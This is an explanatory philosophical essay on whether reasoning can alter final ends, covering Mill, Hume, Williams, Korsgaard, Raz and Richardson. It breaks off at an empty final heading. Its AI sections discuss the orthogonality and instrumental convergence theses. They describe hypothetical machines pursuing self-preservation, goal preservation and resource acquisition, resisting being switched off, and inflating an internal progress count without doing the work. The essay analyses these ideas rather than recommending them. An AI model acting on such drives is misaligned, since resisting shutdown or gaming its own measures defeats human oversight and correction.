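# Can reasoning change an agent's final ends, and do goals follow from intelligence?

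## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake and not only as a means to something else. Philosophers disagree about whether reasoning can change an agent's final ends or only find ways to achieve them. The disagreement also matters in the theory of artificial intelligence, where some people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out which goals are worth having and adopt them, while others hold that a machine could want nothing except paperclips, however intelligent it was. A third view is that every agent's ultimate goal is survival and all its other goals serve that one.

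### A reformer loses his purpose

In his *Autobiography*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill describes losing the ambition he had lived for. From the winter of 1821, his object in life was "to be a reformer of the world". In the autumn of 1826 he asked himself whether it would bring him great joy if all the changes in institutions and opinions he was working for happened that instant, and he answered no. "The end had ceased to charm", he wrote, and he could not see how the means would ever interest him again.

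Mill's reasoning may have only exposed a mistake about means, rather than changed a final end. He had staked his whole happiness on reform, the question he asked himself was about joy, and he says he never wavered in thinking that happiness is the end of life. On this reading, he wanted reform because he expected it to make him happy, and he found out that it wouldn't. Someone who wanted reform for its own sake could have given the same answer and gone back to work, because he wasn't pursuing reform to make himself happy.

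Or perhaps Mill did want reform for its own sake, whatever his theory of happiness implied, and thinking destroyed the desire. His own explanation tends to support this. His teachers had used praise and blame to attach pleasure to the general good, and he came to believe that "the habit of analysis has a tendency to wear away the feelings". But this is an odd way for reasoning to change an end. He never concluded that reform was not worth wanting, and on his account analysis acted more by weakening the desire than by giving him a reason to reject it.

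Mill may also have lost this end because of low mood rather than an argument. He was already in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked the question, and he lost his vanity and personal ambition along with his benevolence. No argument restored the end. His gloom began to lift when a passage in a book of memoirs moved him to tears, and he then found some excitement again in working for the public good.

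The same ambiguity arises for machines. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, discuss a machine that seems to pursue some goal, keeps an internal count of its progress, and then discovers that it can raise the count without doing the work. In their view, the machine's goal was a high count all along, so the designers were wrong about the goal and it never changed. That may well be right about this machine, but any apparent change of final end can be explained this way, and anyone who always does so will never find a real one. A fairer test is whether the agent would still want the thing after becoming convinced that it did nothing for the supposed deeper end, though Mill's memoir does not quite contain the answer in his case.

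### Ends, means and reasoning

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do or what to aim at, rather than about what is the case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* (2024), Wallace and Kiesewetter describe the underlying capacity as that of "resolving, through reflection, the question of what one is to do". Instrumental rationality is the narrower matter of taking effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. Hardly anyone denies that practical reasoning includes this, but there is dispute over whether it also includes any criticism of the ends themselves.

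Some changes in what an agent pursues look like changes of final end but are not. An agent may drop one means for a better one, or trade one end off against another. Someone who gives up leisure for professional success may still want leisure for its own sake as much as before. Miller and colleagues add the case of a conditional goal. An agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false can prove the conjecture and change its whole course of action while keeping the same final goal. An agent can also make a vague end more definite by deciding what would count as achieving it. Philosophers call this specification, and they disagree about whether it changes the end or only makes it more detailed.

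People also change their minds about what their ends are. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) distinguishes this from changing the ends themselves. As an example of changing ends, he describes people who decide to have a child and may foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they do not particularly value it yet and may not even like children. He offers several explanations of such a choice, including that the person already wanted to become someone who cares about another in this way. On that explanation, reasoning does lead to a new final end, but the reason for acquiring it comes from an older end. Most of the philosophical argument is about whether a different kind of reasoning exists, one that brings someone to see an end as not worth having.

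### Two theses about intelligent agents

The orthogonality thesis comes from Bostrom's paper, which describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". His examples are machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island, calculate the decimals of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

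Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that, because the man may still plan superbly, and the orthogonality thesis is only about planning. So one can believe that some final ends are irrational and still accept the thesis, as long as one grants that a very good planner might be irrational in this way. Bostrom also draws support from David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action, but does not rest the thesis on it.

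The qualifier "more or less" is needed because the thesis is false if taken literally, as Armstrong concedes in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a longer defence of the idea. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot function. Armstrong sets such goals aside and defends the claim that highly intelligent agents with more or less any other final goal *can exist*. He does not try to show that goals and intelligence vary freely over time within one agent, so his defence leaves open whether an agent could reason its way out of its goals.

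Miller and colleagues split the thesis along a different line. Write $C(i, g, E)$ for "intelligence level $i$ and final goal $g$ are compatible in environment $E$". On the strong reading, $C(i, g, E)$ holds for more or less every $i$ and $g$ in *any* environment. On the weak reading, for more or less every $i$ and $g$ there is *some* environment in which it holds. The authors accept the weak reading and reject the strong one. A machine far more powerful than everyone around it can keep whatever goal it has. A machine that must deal with a few strong rivals may do better, by the standard of its original goal, if it visibly rewrites that goal so that others can trust its promises. Where many equals compete at the edge of survival, they expect each to give up almost everything it originally wanted. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, uses the same two words differently. For Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality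 Thesis*, the weak form is that an agent with the goal exists somewhere among the possible designs, and the strong form adds that such an agent need not be any more complicated or defective than the goal itself requires.)

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same instrumental goals, because those goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal. He discusses five of these shared instrumental goals.

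- Self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working for its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, or goal preservation: an agent that keeps its final goal is more likely to bring that goal about later.
- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning makes for better decisions.
- Technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning what the agent has into what it values.
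- Resource acquisition, for much the same reason.

Miller and colleagues draw an analogy with a stranger, who we can safely assume wants health and money even if we know nothing about them. The prediction is about tendencies. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines one such goal, power, and states the claim as a "default tendency" among agents with most possible final goals, at least if they are instrumentally rational.

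### Possible and likely

Knowing which agents are possible helps very little in predicting which agents anyone will meet. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. The case for bare possibility is strong. Armstrong points out that anyone who denies it for some goal must hold, among other things, that a highly motivated human society with a million years and huge resources could not design an effective agent with that goal.

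The claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible is easily confused with a much stronger one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes it from the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically independent, so that learning how intelligent an agent is gives no information about what it wants. In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the orthogonality thesis to imply little or no relationship between the two. When the wording changed, 10 of 13 chose options about possibility. Polls this small show only that readers can interpret the name either way. But the post is right that showing a pairing is possible establishes almost nothing about how probable it is.

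Objections to the thesis need the same sorting. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) rejects orthogonality for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they absorb human values from the same text that gives them their knowledge. If he is right, capable systems trained on human writing will tend to have recognisably human values, but a paperclip maximiser built in some other way remains possible. Heylighen also argues that an intelligence without such values to pick out what is relevant would face more possibilities than any physical computer could evaluate. If this objection works, it does count against the possibility of a paperclip maximiser.

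### Can it, would it, and would everyone agree?

The rest of this report separates three questions: whether reasoning can change a final end, whether it would do so in agents who reason well, and whether different reasoners would reach the same ends.

Whether an agent can change its final goals by reasoning is a separate question from whether it would. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström thinks superintelligent machines would sometimes reflect on their final goals and would be capable of changing them as a result. He thinks they would rarely or never do so, except in special situations involving other agents, because they would judge a new goal by how well it served their current one. For example, a paperclip maximiser wondering whether to care about ecosystems instead would compare the two goals by the number of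 paperclips each would produce.

Even if agents often revise their final ends on reflection, they might not come to agree. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe one account, internalism about reasons, on which practical reasoning works out what follows from motivations a person already has. On this account, two people who start from different motivations could both reason without error and give up ends they used to hold, yet still differ as much as they did at the start. Externalists, who think that reasons do not depend on prior motivation, can more easily expect agreement, but they still need to show that reasoners would recognise the same reasons and respond to them.

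Agreement could also arise without anyone judging one end better than another. In the crowded world that Miller and colleagues imagine, competition forces the surviving machines to converge on nearly the same goals.

One agent reasoning its way to a new final goal therefore does not refute the orthogonality thesis. An opponent has to show that nearly every sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever goals it started with, would be driven to a narrow range of goals. Yudkowsky calls such claims "inevitablist". In one of his examples, a machine reflects on paperclips, finds them stupid and decides to value all sapient life. In another, a machine ends up pursuing only its own survival, however its makers built it.

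### Survival as the one end underneath

The second of those examples belongs to a position that doesn't fit either side of the debate well. On the survival view, goals differ on the surface, but a single ultimate end underlies them all. Reasoning might replace any number of surface goals without changing that end, and different agents would share it without having reasoned their way to it. In Mill's case, both reform and happiness would be surface goals.

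The view usually draws on evolution. Heylighen holds that the many values of living things stand in for fitness, which is success in leaving surviving offspring or copies relative to others in the population. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. The view is most open to challenge on whether the animal *wants* fitness or just wants to be rid of the taste. Heylighen does not extend the view to today's AI, which he thinks has no drive toward fitness because natural selection did not shape it.

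Agents will protect themselves if survival is the one final end, but if instrumental convergence is true, agents with all sorts of other final ends will too. Seeing an agent resist being switched off is therefore weak evidence for either view over the other. To tell them apart, one would have to find out what the agent does when surviving no longer helps it get anything else it wants.

### What could count as evidence

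Whether reasoning can change a final end is mainly a question for philosophical argument, because much of it depends on what should count as reasoning and what should count as an end. Philosophical argument can also show that a particular combination of goals and intelligence is coherent, but not how common it is. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under given preferences, can show whether an idealised agent has reason to keep its goals. The result applies to real agents only to the extent that they resemble the idealised one. Evolutionary theory can help explain where an agent's ends came from, which is a separate question from what the agent now wants for its own sake.

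Studies of people bear most directly on the "would" question. But they cover only one species and, as with Mill, a change that follows a bout of thinking may owe more to mood, upbringing or company than to the thinking. With language models, researchers can vary the instructions and the stakes and run the same situation thousands of times. However, the values a model writes down may differ from whatever guides its behaviour, and it learned to write about values from people. The orthogonality thesis requires only that capable agents with strange, stable goals can exist, so a single such system would support it directly. A thousand systems with decent goals would not refute it, though they would be good news about the methods that produced them.

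## The case that reason finds only means

### Hume's argument

The best-known argument for limiting reason to means comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. "Passion" here covers desires, aversions and emotions, including quiet ones that a person hardly notices. The argument goes roughly like this:

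1. Reasoning discovers truths. Some are about relations between ideas, as in mathematics, and the rest are about matters of fact, which for practical purposes means causes and effects.
2. Mathematical truths move nobody by themselves. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt.
3. Truths about causes and effects move nobody who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. The prospect of pleasure or pain produces a desire or an aversion, and reasoning then directs that impulse towards whatever would bring the thing about or prevent it.
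4. So reason alone never produces an action.
5. Only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse. Reason has no impulse of its own, so it cannot oppose a passion either.

Hence Hume's line that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

The argument depends heavily on step 3, where Hume takes reason to be "nothing but the discovery of this connexion" between causes and effects. Someone who thinks reason can also discover that an end is worth pursuing will reply that this leaves out the capacity in dispute. Another of Hume's arguments starts from the claim that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false. On his view, conflict with reason is conflict with truth, so a passion cannot conflict with reason. Hume claims that when he is angry he no more refers to anything beyond himself than when he is thirsty or "more than five foot high". This is hard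 to believe, since people are usually angry at someone and about something.

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may misjudge causes and effects and so choose means that will not achieve the end. Someone who longs for a fruit because they think it is delicious will stop longing for it once they learn that it isn't. Even then, strictly speaking, the judgment was unreasonable, not the passion. On Hume's view, a passion that involves no false belief is not contrary to reason. A man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched makes no mistake of reason, and neither does a man who chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger some slight unease. Hume says the same of someone who prefers what they admit is their own lesser good, so on his view reason does not require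 prudence either.

Hume has an explanation for why people often feel that reason has overruled a desire. He says that calm desires, such as benevolence, love of life, kindness to children and a general appetite for good, cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. This may well explain many cases where someone seems to reason their way to a new end. But Hume gives no independent way to tell a calm desire from reasoning, so the explanation protects his argument from counterexamples without adding much support to it.

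### Where justification stops

Hume, in *Enquiries Concerning the Human Understanding and Concerning the Principles of Morals*, adds an argument from regress. Ask a man why he exercises, and he will say that he wants to stay healthy. Ask why he wants health, and he will say that sickness is painful. Ask why he hates pain, and he has no further end to mention. Justifications of this kind have to stop somewhere if they are not to go on forever or in a circle, and they stop at an end that nothing else justifies. (Aristotle had already remarked that we do not deliberate about ends.)

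This is correct, but it follows almost directly from what "final end" means. To conclude that reason has no bearing on final ends, one must also assume that an end can be justified only by citing another end. Someone might instead say that the reason to avoid pain is how it feels, which is a fact about pain rather than a further goal. A Humean will answer that this fact is a reason only for those who dislike the feeling. That may be so, but it restates the Humean view, which the regress does not support.

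The same regress arises for beliefs. People justify one belief by another until they reach beliefs for which they have no further argument, such as the belief that their memory is mostly reliable. Few philosophers conclude that nothing could count against those beliefs.

### Direction of fit

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's basket doesn't match his own list, the mistake is in what he bought, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the mistake is in the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, because a belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken. Desires are like the shopper's list, because a desire isn't mistaken just because the world doesn't match it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. It fixes the problem with Hume's odd claim about anger,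 because it allows a desire to be about something without being true or false.

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, uses the distinction to argue that every action done for a reason involves a desire. Acting for a reason involves having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. Such a state is a desire, so a belief alone is never enough to motivate the action. Smith replaces the metaphor of fit with dispositions. Roughly, the belief that it is raining tends to disappear when someone looks outside and sees no rain, while the desire for rain tends to persist and disposes the person to do something about it, if possible.

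One worry is how much counts as a desire. Hopes and wishes also have the shopper's direction of fit, so Smith restates the theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", a broader class. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he has to be careful here, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then it is trivially true that there is a desire behind every action, and the claim needs no argument.

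A more serious limitation is that Smith's conclusion concerns what must be present when someone acts and leaves open how it got there. Suppose a woman comes to judge that the suffering of animals matters, and because of that judgment starts wanting to relieve it for its own sake. When she acts, she has a desire, as Smith requires, but her reasoning produced it. To rule this out, a Humean needs the further claim that reasoning leads to a new desire only if it starts from an old one. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, Philip Pettit objects that Smith's paper fails to highlight the central issue and offers no argument that would settle it in the Humeans' favour.

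### Reasons that start from what an agent already wants

Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, defends something close to that further claim, though about reasons for action rather than desires. Williams holds that an agent has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead to it from the agent's existing motivations, which he calls the agent's "subjective motivational set", or $S$. Motivations that depend on false beliefs don't count. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although he thinks he does.

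Williams's main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Suppose that nothing in his $S$ would lead him to enlist, however well he deliberated. His family might still say that he has an *external* reason to enlist, one that holds whatever he wants. Williams objects that a reason must be able to explain why someone acts, and an external reason could explain Owen's enlisting only if he came to believe he had that reason and the belief moved him. Owen would also have to acquire this motivation by deliberating correctly, rather than by being swept along by his family's rhetoric. But deliberation has to start from some motivation, and by hypothesis none of Owen's leads to enlisting. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false,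 incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else, perhaps that things would be better if Owen enlisted.

So far this sounds like Hume. But Williams is generous about what deliberation includes. Among his examples are:

- finding the most convenient or pleasant way to satisfy a desire
- fitting several desires together, for instance by satisfying them at different times
- deciding which of two irreconcilable desires matters more
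- deciding what would make for an entertaining evening, given that one wants entertainment
- imagining an outcome more concretely, and losing the desire for it or gaining a new one

He even says that discovering a causal means to an end is not in itself a piece of practical reasoning. He allows $S$ to contain loyalties, emotional patterns and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways, as well as ordinary desires. He accepts that some notions of rationality are not purely means-end, and denies only that what is rational for an agent could be wholly independent of the agent's existing motivations.

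This means Williams gives much weaker support to the means-only view than people tend to assume. If someone wants fame for its own sake, imagines in detail what being famous would be like and stops wanting it, they have lost a final end through what Williams counts as deliberation. He sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". But he rejects the idea that correct deliberation would bring everyone to the same conclusion, whatever motivations they began with.

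Even that more modest claim is open to challenge. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks that readers have universally misunderstood Williams's argument, and calls it "perplexingly weak" on the standard interpretations. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes an influential criticism in *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986). She separates doubt about whether reason can give us substantive guidance on what to do from doubt about whether it can motivate us to do it, and argues that the second doubt has no force independent of the first.

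Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, sets out Korsgaard's argument before criticising it. Korsgaard agrees with Hume and Williams that reasons must be capable of motivating people, but adds that this means people *insofar as they are rational*. She thinks it plain that rage, grief or illness can stop someone from taking an obvious and available means to their own end. On Hume's account this cannot happen, since a person who doesn't take the means must not really want the end, or must want something else more. But if a good reason about means can fail to move someone, then a consideration about ends that fails to move someone may also be a good reason. The dispute then depends on whether there are rational principles for choosing ends. If there are, the capacity to be moved by them could be part of every rational being's motivational set $S$, and Williams's requirement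 that deliberation start from $S$ would exclude nothing.

Russell replies that Korsgaard explains only why reasons sometimes fail to move people. She cites grief or illness in those cases, but when reasons do move someone, she says that no explanation is needed beyond the person's being rational. She compares this to belief, where nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why a sound argument convinces a rational person. Russell thinks the comparison is weakest on the point at issue, because believing something does not set the body in motion. His analogy is a flame held to something flammable. If the material does not burn, damp might explain why, but it would not explain how flames set things alight. Humeans can explain more easily how reasons move people. As Donald Hubin puts it in *What's Special about Humeanism*, they tie reasons to motivation by grounding reasons in desires, which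 already motivate.

Korsgaard seems right that a person's failure to be moved by a consideration is poor evidence that it is not a reason. But her reply helps less with predicting what an intelligent agent will do. She holds that every *rational* being can respond to principles about ends, so a being that couldn't would be irrational by her standard, but it might still be very good at getting what it wanted.

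### Why take the means to one's ends?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard later argued that the part of reason Humeans wanted to keep, the requirement to take the means to one's ends, cannot stand alone. She says that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles directing us to adopt certain ends.

Part of the difficulty is that a person must be able to break a requirement. If whatever I end up pursuing counts as what I wanted most, I can never fail to pursue what I want most. The Humean might therefore say that people ought to take the means to their ends whether or not they care about doing so. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, that is itself an objective norm, and it is then hard to see why it should be the only one.

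Another problem is where the reason to take the means would come from. In *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, White imagines deciding, for no good reason, to rotate the square tiles in a bathroom by 90 degrees, which will leave the floor looking and working exactly as before. If having an end gives one a reason to take the means, the decision creates reasons to tear up the tiles, turn them and stick them down again. But those steps together are the end, so a pointless decision would have created the reasons to carry it out. Philosophers call this the bootstrapping problem. It looks worse with evil ends, since deciding to kill someone surely does not give a would-be murderer a reason to buy poison.

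A common response is to change what the requirement applies to. Write $E$ for "you intend the end", $M$ for "you intend the means you believe necessary" and $O(\ldots)$ for "you ought to make it the case that". The troublesome version is

$$E \rightarrow O(M)$$

which tells the murderer to buy the poison. The alternative is

$$O(E \rightarrow M)$$

which he can satisfy just as well by giving up the murder. The philosopher John Broome developed this approach, and Wallace (2001) uses a version of it to argue that the requirement can bind people whose ends are not worth pursuing. For Wallace, the fault lies in inconsistent beliefs. Someone who intends an end must believe it possible. If she also believes that it is possible only if she intends the means, and knows that she doesn't intend them, her beliefs do not fit together.

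Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, thinks this brings the bootstrapping back. If I have a reason either to drop the end or to take the means, then taking the means is one way of doing what I have reason to do, so I have some reason to take them. He also finds the appeal to inconsistency unconvincing. Discovering a contradiction among our beliefs shows that at least one of them is false, but most of us already knew that some of our beliefs were false, and the discovery gives us no general reason to drop any particular one.

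Raz separates the reason for taking a means from the fault of not taking it. The reason comes from the value of the end, whether or not the agent has adopted it. A mother who cares only about her career still has a reason to buy food for her two-year-old. Someone who fails to pursue their own ends, whether saint or murderer, is functioning badly as an agent, but this doesn't show that their ends gave them a reason to act. Raz therefore doubts that there is a distinctive instrumental kind of reason or rationality, let alone one basic enough to be the whole of practical reason.

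On Raz's account, reasons to take the means come from the worth of the end. Humeans think an end has no worth beyond the fact that someone wants it, so if Raz is right, they can't explain why anyone has a reason to take the means. However, Raz assumes that some things are valuable and that their value gives people reasons. Humeans deny this, so his paper shows what follows if they are wrong but can't be used to refute them.

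Humeans can also deny that reason requires people to take the means to their ends. In *Against All Reason*, Finlay argues that people must be able to violate a genuine instrumental norm, but that we must also be able to reasonably expect them to meet it, and that no interpretation of the norm passes both tests. He suggests that reason contains no such norm and that any requirement to take the means comes from desire. This position may be closer to Hume's own than the view usually called Humean. In the *Treatise* passage, Hume treats a bad choice of means as a false judgment about causes and effects, and he does not add a separate rule of reason that requires people to pursue their ends.

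The drawback is that a Humean can no longer say that someone who neglects the means to their ends violates a norm of reason, only that this person is less likely to get what they want. This weaker claim is enough for the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence in Bostrom's sense is a skill, and an agent can have a skill whether or not it ought to use it.

### What this could establish about any possible agent

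If Hume's argument works, it applies to every agent that has beliefs and desires, including ones very unlike us. No belief could then give an agent a new final end without help from something it already wanted, so more intelligence would not give it one either. A study of actual agents could not provide such a general result. However, the claim that passions arise from the prospect of pleasure or pain seems specific to human psychology, and it might not hold for an agent built differently.

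Suppose engineers designed a machine to adopt as its goal whatever it concluded was most worth pursuing. If it could reach any conclusions about that, its reasoning would change what it aimed at. A Humean could say that the machine had a single final end throughout, to pursue whatever is most worthwhile, and was only finding out what that was. This may be a fair description, but a Humean view broad enough to include it no longer implies that the machine will keep pursuing what it pursued at first. Whether reasoning can change what an agent pursues in this way depends on whether the agent has such a motivation, and we can't learn from the philosophical argument how many agents do.

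The argument gives much better support to the claim that an agent *need not* care whether its ends are worth having. Planning well does not seem to require it. Korsgaard's criticisms, even if they succeed, leave this claim mostly intact, because they are about what it takes to be rational or to have reasons. Her more ambitious attempt to derive morality from agency itself would, if it worked, show that a planner without this concern was not fully an agent, but it would not obviously show that the planner was any less effective.

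Hume's argument also does not guarantee that an agent's ends will stay the same. He denies that reasoning alone can produce or remove a passion, but passions can come and go from other causes, as Mill's may have done when his nerves were dull. A machine that could not be argued out of wanting paperclips might still stop wanting them because of a memory fault or because someone modified it.

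## How reasoning could change a final end

### What contributes to an end

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Many translators write "means", but the Greek phrase is closer to "things that contribute to an end". Some philosophers who think reasoning can change final ends start from this wider phrase, even though the passage sounds like an early version of the means-only view.

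Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes things that cause an end, as a drug causes relief from pain, from things that are part of what achieving the end amounts to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of playing one measure of a sonata, which is part of performing the sonata rather than a cause of it. If we can deliberate about the parts of an end as well as its causes, someone who wants to live well can deliberate about what living well consists in. Wiggins reads Aristotle this way, and says that Aristotle regarded discovering and specifying the end as an intellectual problem.

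In *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation About Ends*, Cammack (2013) argues that Aristotle meant it literally when he said that people do not deliberate about ends. If deciding what counts as the end were one of the "things that contribute to an end", she argues, "deliberating about the end" would have no meaning, yet Aristotle repeatedly distinguishes the two. In her view, he used "deliberation" narrowly, for choosing between options within one's power, and thought that nature gives people the end of flourishing. When he asks what flourishing is, he uses other verbs, such as "examine" and "define". So on her reading, people can reason about what their ultimate end consists in, but they can't exchange it for another.

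### Making a vague end definite

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai stated the opposite view in the title of a 1962 paper, "Deliberation is of Ends". *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him with Williams as holding that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. His everyday examples include relieving a headache and protecting one's stomach. Someone who knows that a pill will cure her headache but upset her stomach has all the facts about means, and still has to decide which end matters more. But as Cammack notes, Kolnai's "ends" serve broader "themes" or "interests", so these examples show people weighing ends without revising a final one.

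Specifying an end comes closer to revising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear about what either requires. They can't look for means until they have a clearer idea of their aim. Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as a relation between two ends, and distinguishes it from applying a rule and from finding a means.

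Suppose a violinist, Nadia, wants a concert career for its own sake. She would still want it if she expected to be just as happy as a dentist. She reasons as follows:

1. I want a concert career.
2. I could have one as a touring soloist, in an orchestra or in a string quartet.
3. I also care about playing with people I know well, and about living near my father.
4. A quartet based in my home city fits best with all of this.
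5. So the career I am aiming at is a career in a quartet.

Nadia's end was "a concert career" and is now "a career in a quartet". Whether her final end has changed depends on how she would respond if the quartet failed and an orchestra offered her a job. If she would see the orchestra as another way to have the career she always wanted, she had only picked one way of achieving the same end. *Choosing Ends* (Schmidtz 2008) makes this point against the reading of Aristotle that Wiggins favours. For example, we can deliberate about whether to run two miles without deliberating about whether to get some exercise. But if Nadia would now see the orchestra as a failure to get what she wanted, her final end has changed, because something that would once have satisfied it no longer does.

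Richardson expects the objection that people may change their ends while deliberating without doing so rationally. He answers in his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, that a person should specify an end in whatever way makes all of their ends fit together best. By this standard, Nadia could be wrong. If the quartet would spend ten months of the year on tour, her fourth premise is false and she should reconsider. Someone who simply lost interest in being a soloist would have made no claim that the touring schedule could disprove.

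Fit is probably not enough by itself. According to *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a small change in circumstances can radically change what coheres best. Nadia's father might move to a city with a good orchestra and no quartets. If she re-specified her career every time something like this happened, she would never have one, so a reasonable standard has to give some weight to sticking with an end.

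### Was a deeper end there all along?

A Humean can say that Nadia's final end never changed. Perhaps she always wanted happiness, or wanted her ends to cohere, and only learned that a quartet would serve this deeper end better.

The test suggested for Mill's case also applies to happiness. If Nadia would give up the violin once convinced that dentistry would make her happier, she wanted the music career as a means to happiness, and the Humean is right. If she wouldn't, and the Humean still insists that she must find some special happiness in being a musician, the Humean is using "happiness" to mean whatever she wants.

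Schmidtz makes the same complaint about psychological egoism, the view that people only ever act for their own benefit. Its defenders explain anonymous gifts to charity by the "psychic" rewards of giving, which makes the view compatible with any behaviour, so it makes no predictions. He adds that people can't get such a reward from helping others unless they already care about them. It would be strange for a man to help a woman across the street and then tell her that he would rather a bus had hit her, but that he had to help her to get a warm feeling. Some pleasures, such as a hot bath, don't depend on caring about something else, but Nadia's pride in playing well surely does.

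"Happiness" can also refer to a good life as a whole. The philosopher Charles Taylor says that a good life is good partly because it includes contemplation, rather than contemplation being good because it belongs to a good life (quoted in Garver's review of Richardson's book *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*). If happiness in this sense includes playing the violin, Nadia can play "for the sake of happiness" without playing as a means to anything.

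The appeal to coherence has a different weakness. A person who drops a belief because it contradicts the evidence may just be reasoning, not acting on a desire for consistent beliefs. If Nadia needed a further end of coherence to make her ends fit together, then it seems she would also need a further end of being effective to take the means to her ends, and yet another end to take the means to that one. Humeans usually avoid this regress by saying that finding means is part of how people reason, but then they need some reason not to say the same about making ends fit together.

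They could instead widen their theory. *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality* describes an account with principles of coherence as well as principles for deriving means. In its example, someone realises that they cannot both swim in a race and watch a soccer match at the same time, and gives up one of these ends. This account seems sensible, but anyone who accepts it has allowed that reasoning can remove an end as well as find means. A Humean can still say, correctly, that Nadia reasoned entirely from things she already cared about, which is much the same as what Williams requires of deliberation.

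### Ends that support one another

So far, Nadia has revised one end while holding others steady. Hume's regress argument suggests that she must eventually reach an end she can only take as given. Richardson denies this, because he doesn't think one end has to justify all the rest.

Richardson first has to answer the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought that people could choose rationally between conflicting ends only if they could measure them on a common scale. According to Garver, Richardson replies that Sidgwick confused how general a judgment is with how much authority it has. Some of our firmest practical judgments are about particular cases. Nadia may be quite sure that she should not miss the last months of her father's life, and much less sure of any principle that ranks family against music. She can then use that judgment to correct her general idea of a good career.

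On the regress, Richardson accepts that every justification stops somewhere but denies that they must all stop in the same place. The person deliberating decides when to stop, and can start again later from somewhere else. This year Nadia might decide whether to teach by asking what it would do for her playing. In ten years, she might ask whether her playing still gives her anything worth teaching. The logic is easier to see with symbols. For justifications $j$ and ends $e$, the regress argument gives us

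$$\forall j\,\exists e\;\; j \text{ stops at } e$$

while the claim that some end is beyond justification is

$$\exists e\,\forall j\;\; j \text{ does not support } e.$$

The first claim doesn't imply the second if ends can support one another.

Schmidtz describes one such circle. People pursue some ends as means to their final ends. Having final ends gives them something to live for, which strengthens their will to survive, and surviving lets them pursue those ends. He compares the desire that starts the process to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at first and then leaves behind. He thinks the circle isn't vicious because its links are factual claims, which could be false. For example, having something to live for might make no difference to whether people survive.

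One might still ask whether the whole set of ends is worth having. Schmidtz replies that if every end in the set is justified, so is the set. This inference seems hasty. A man might live only to collect bottle caps, and collecting might be all that keeps him alive. His ends support one another as well as anyone's do, but this gives him no reason to think a different life would have been worse. Mutual support shows how someone could have no end that is simply given, but it is little help in deciding whether another person should share those ends.

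Garver notes that if reasoning can support an end today, it can also overturn that end later, so some people may feel safer holding their ends without reasons.

### What the pursuit costs

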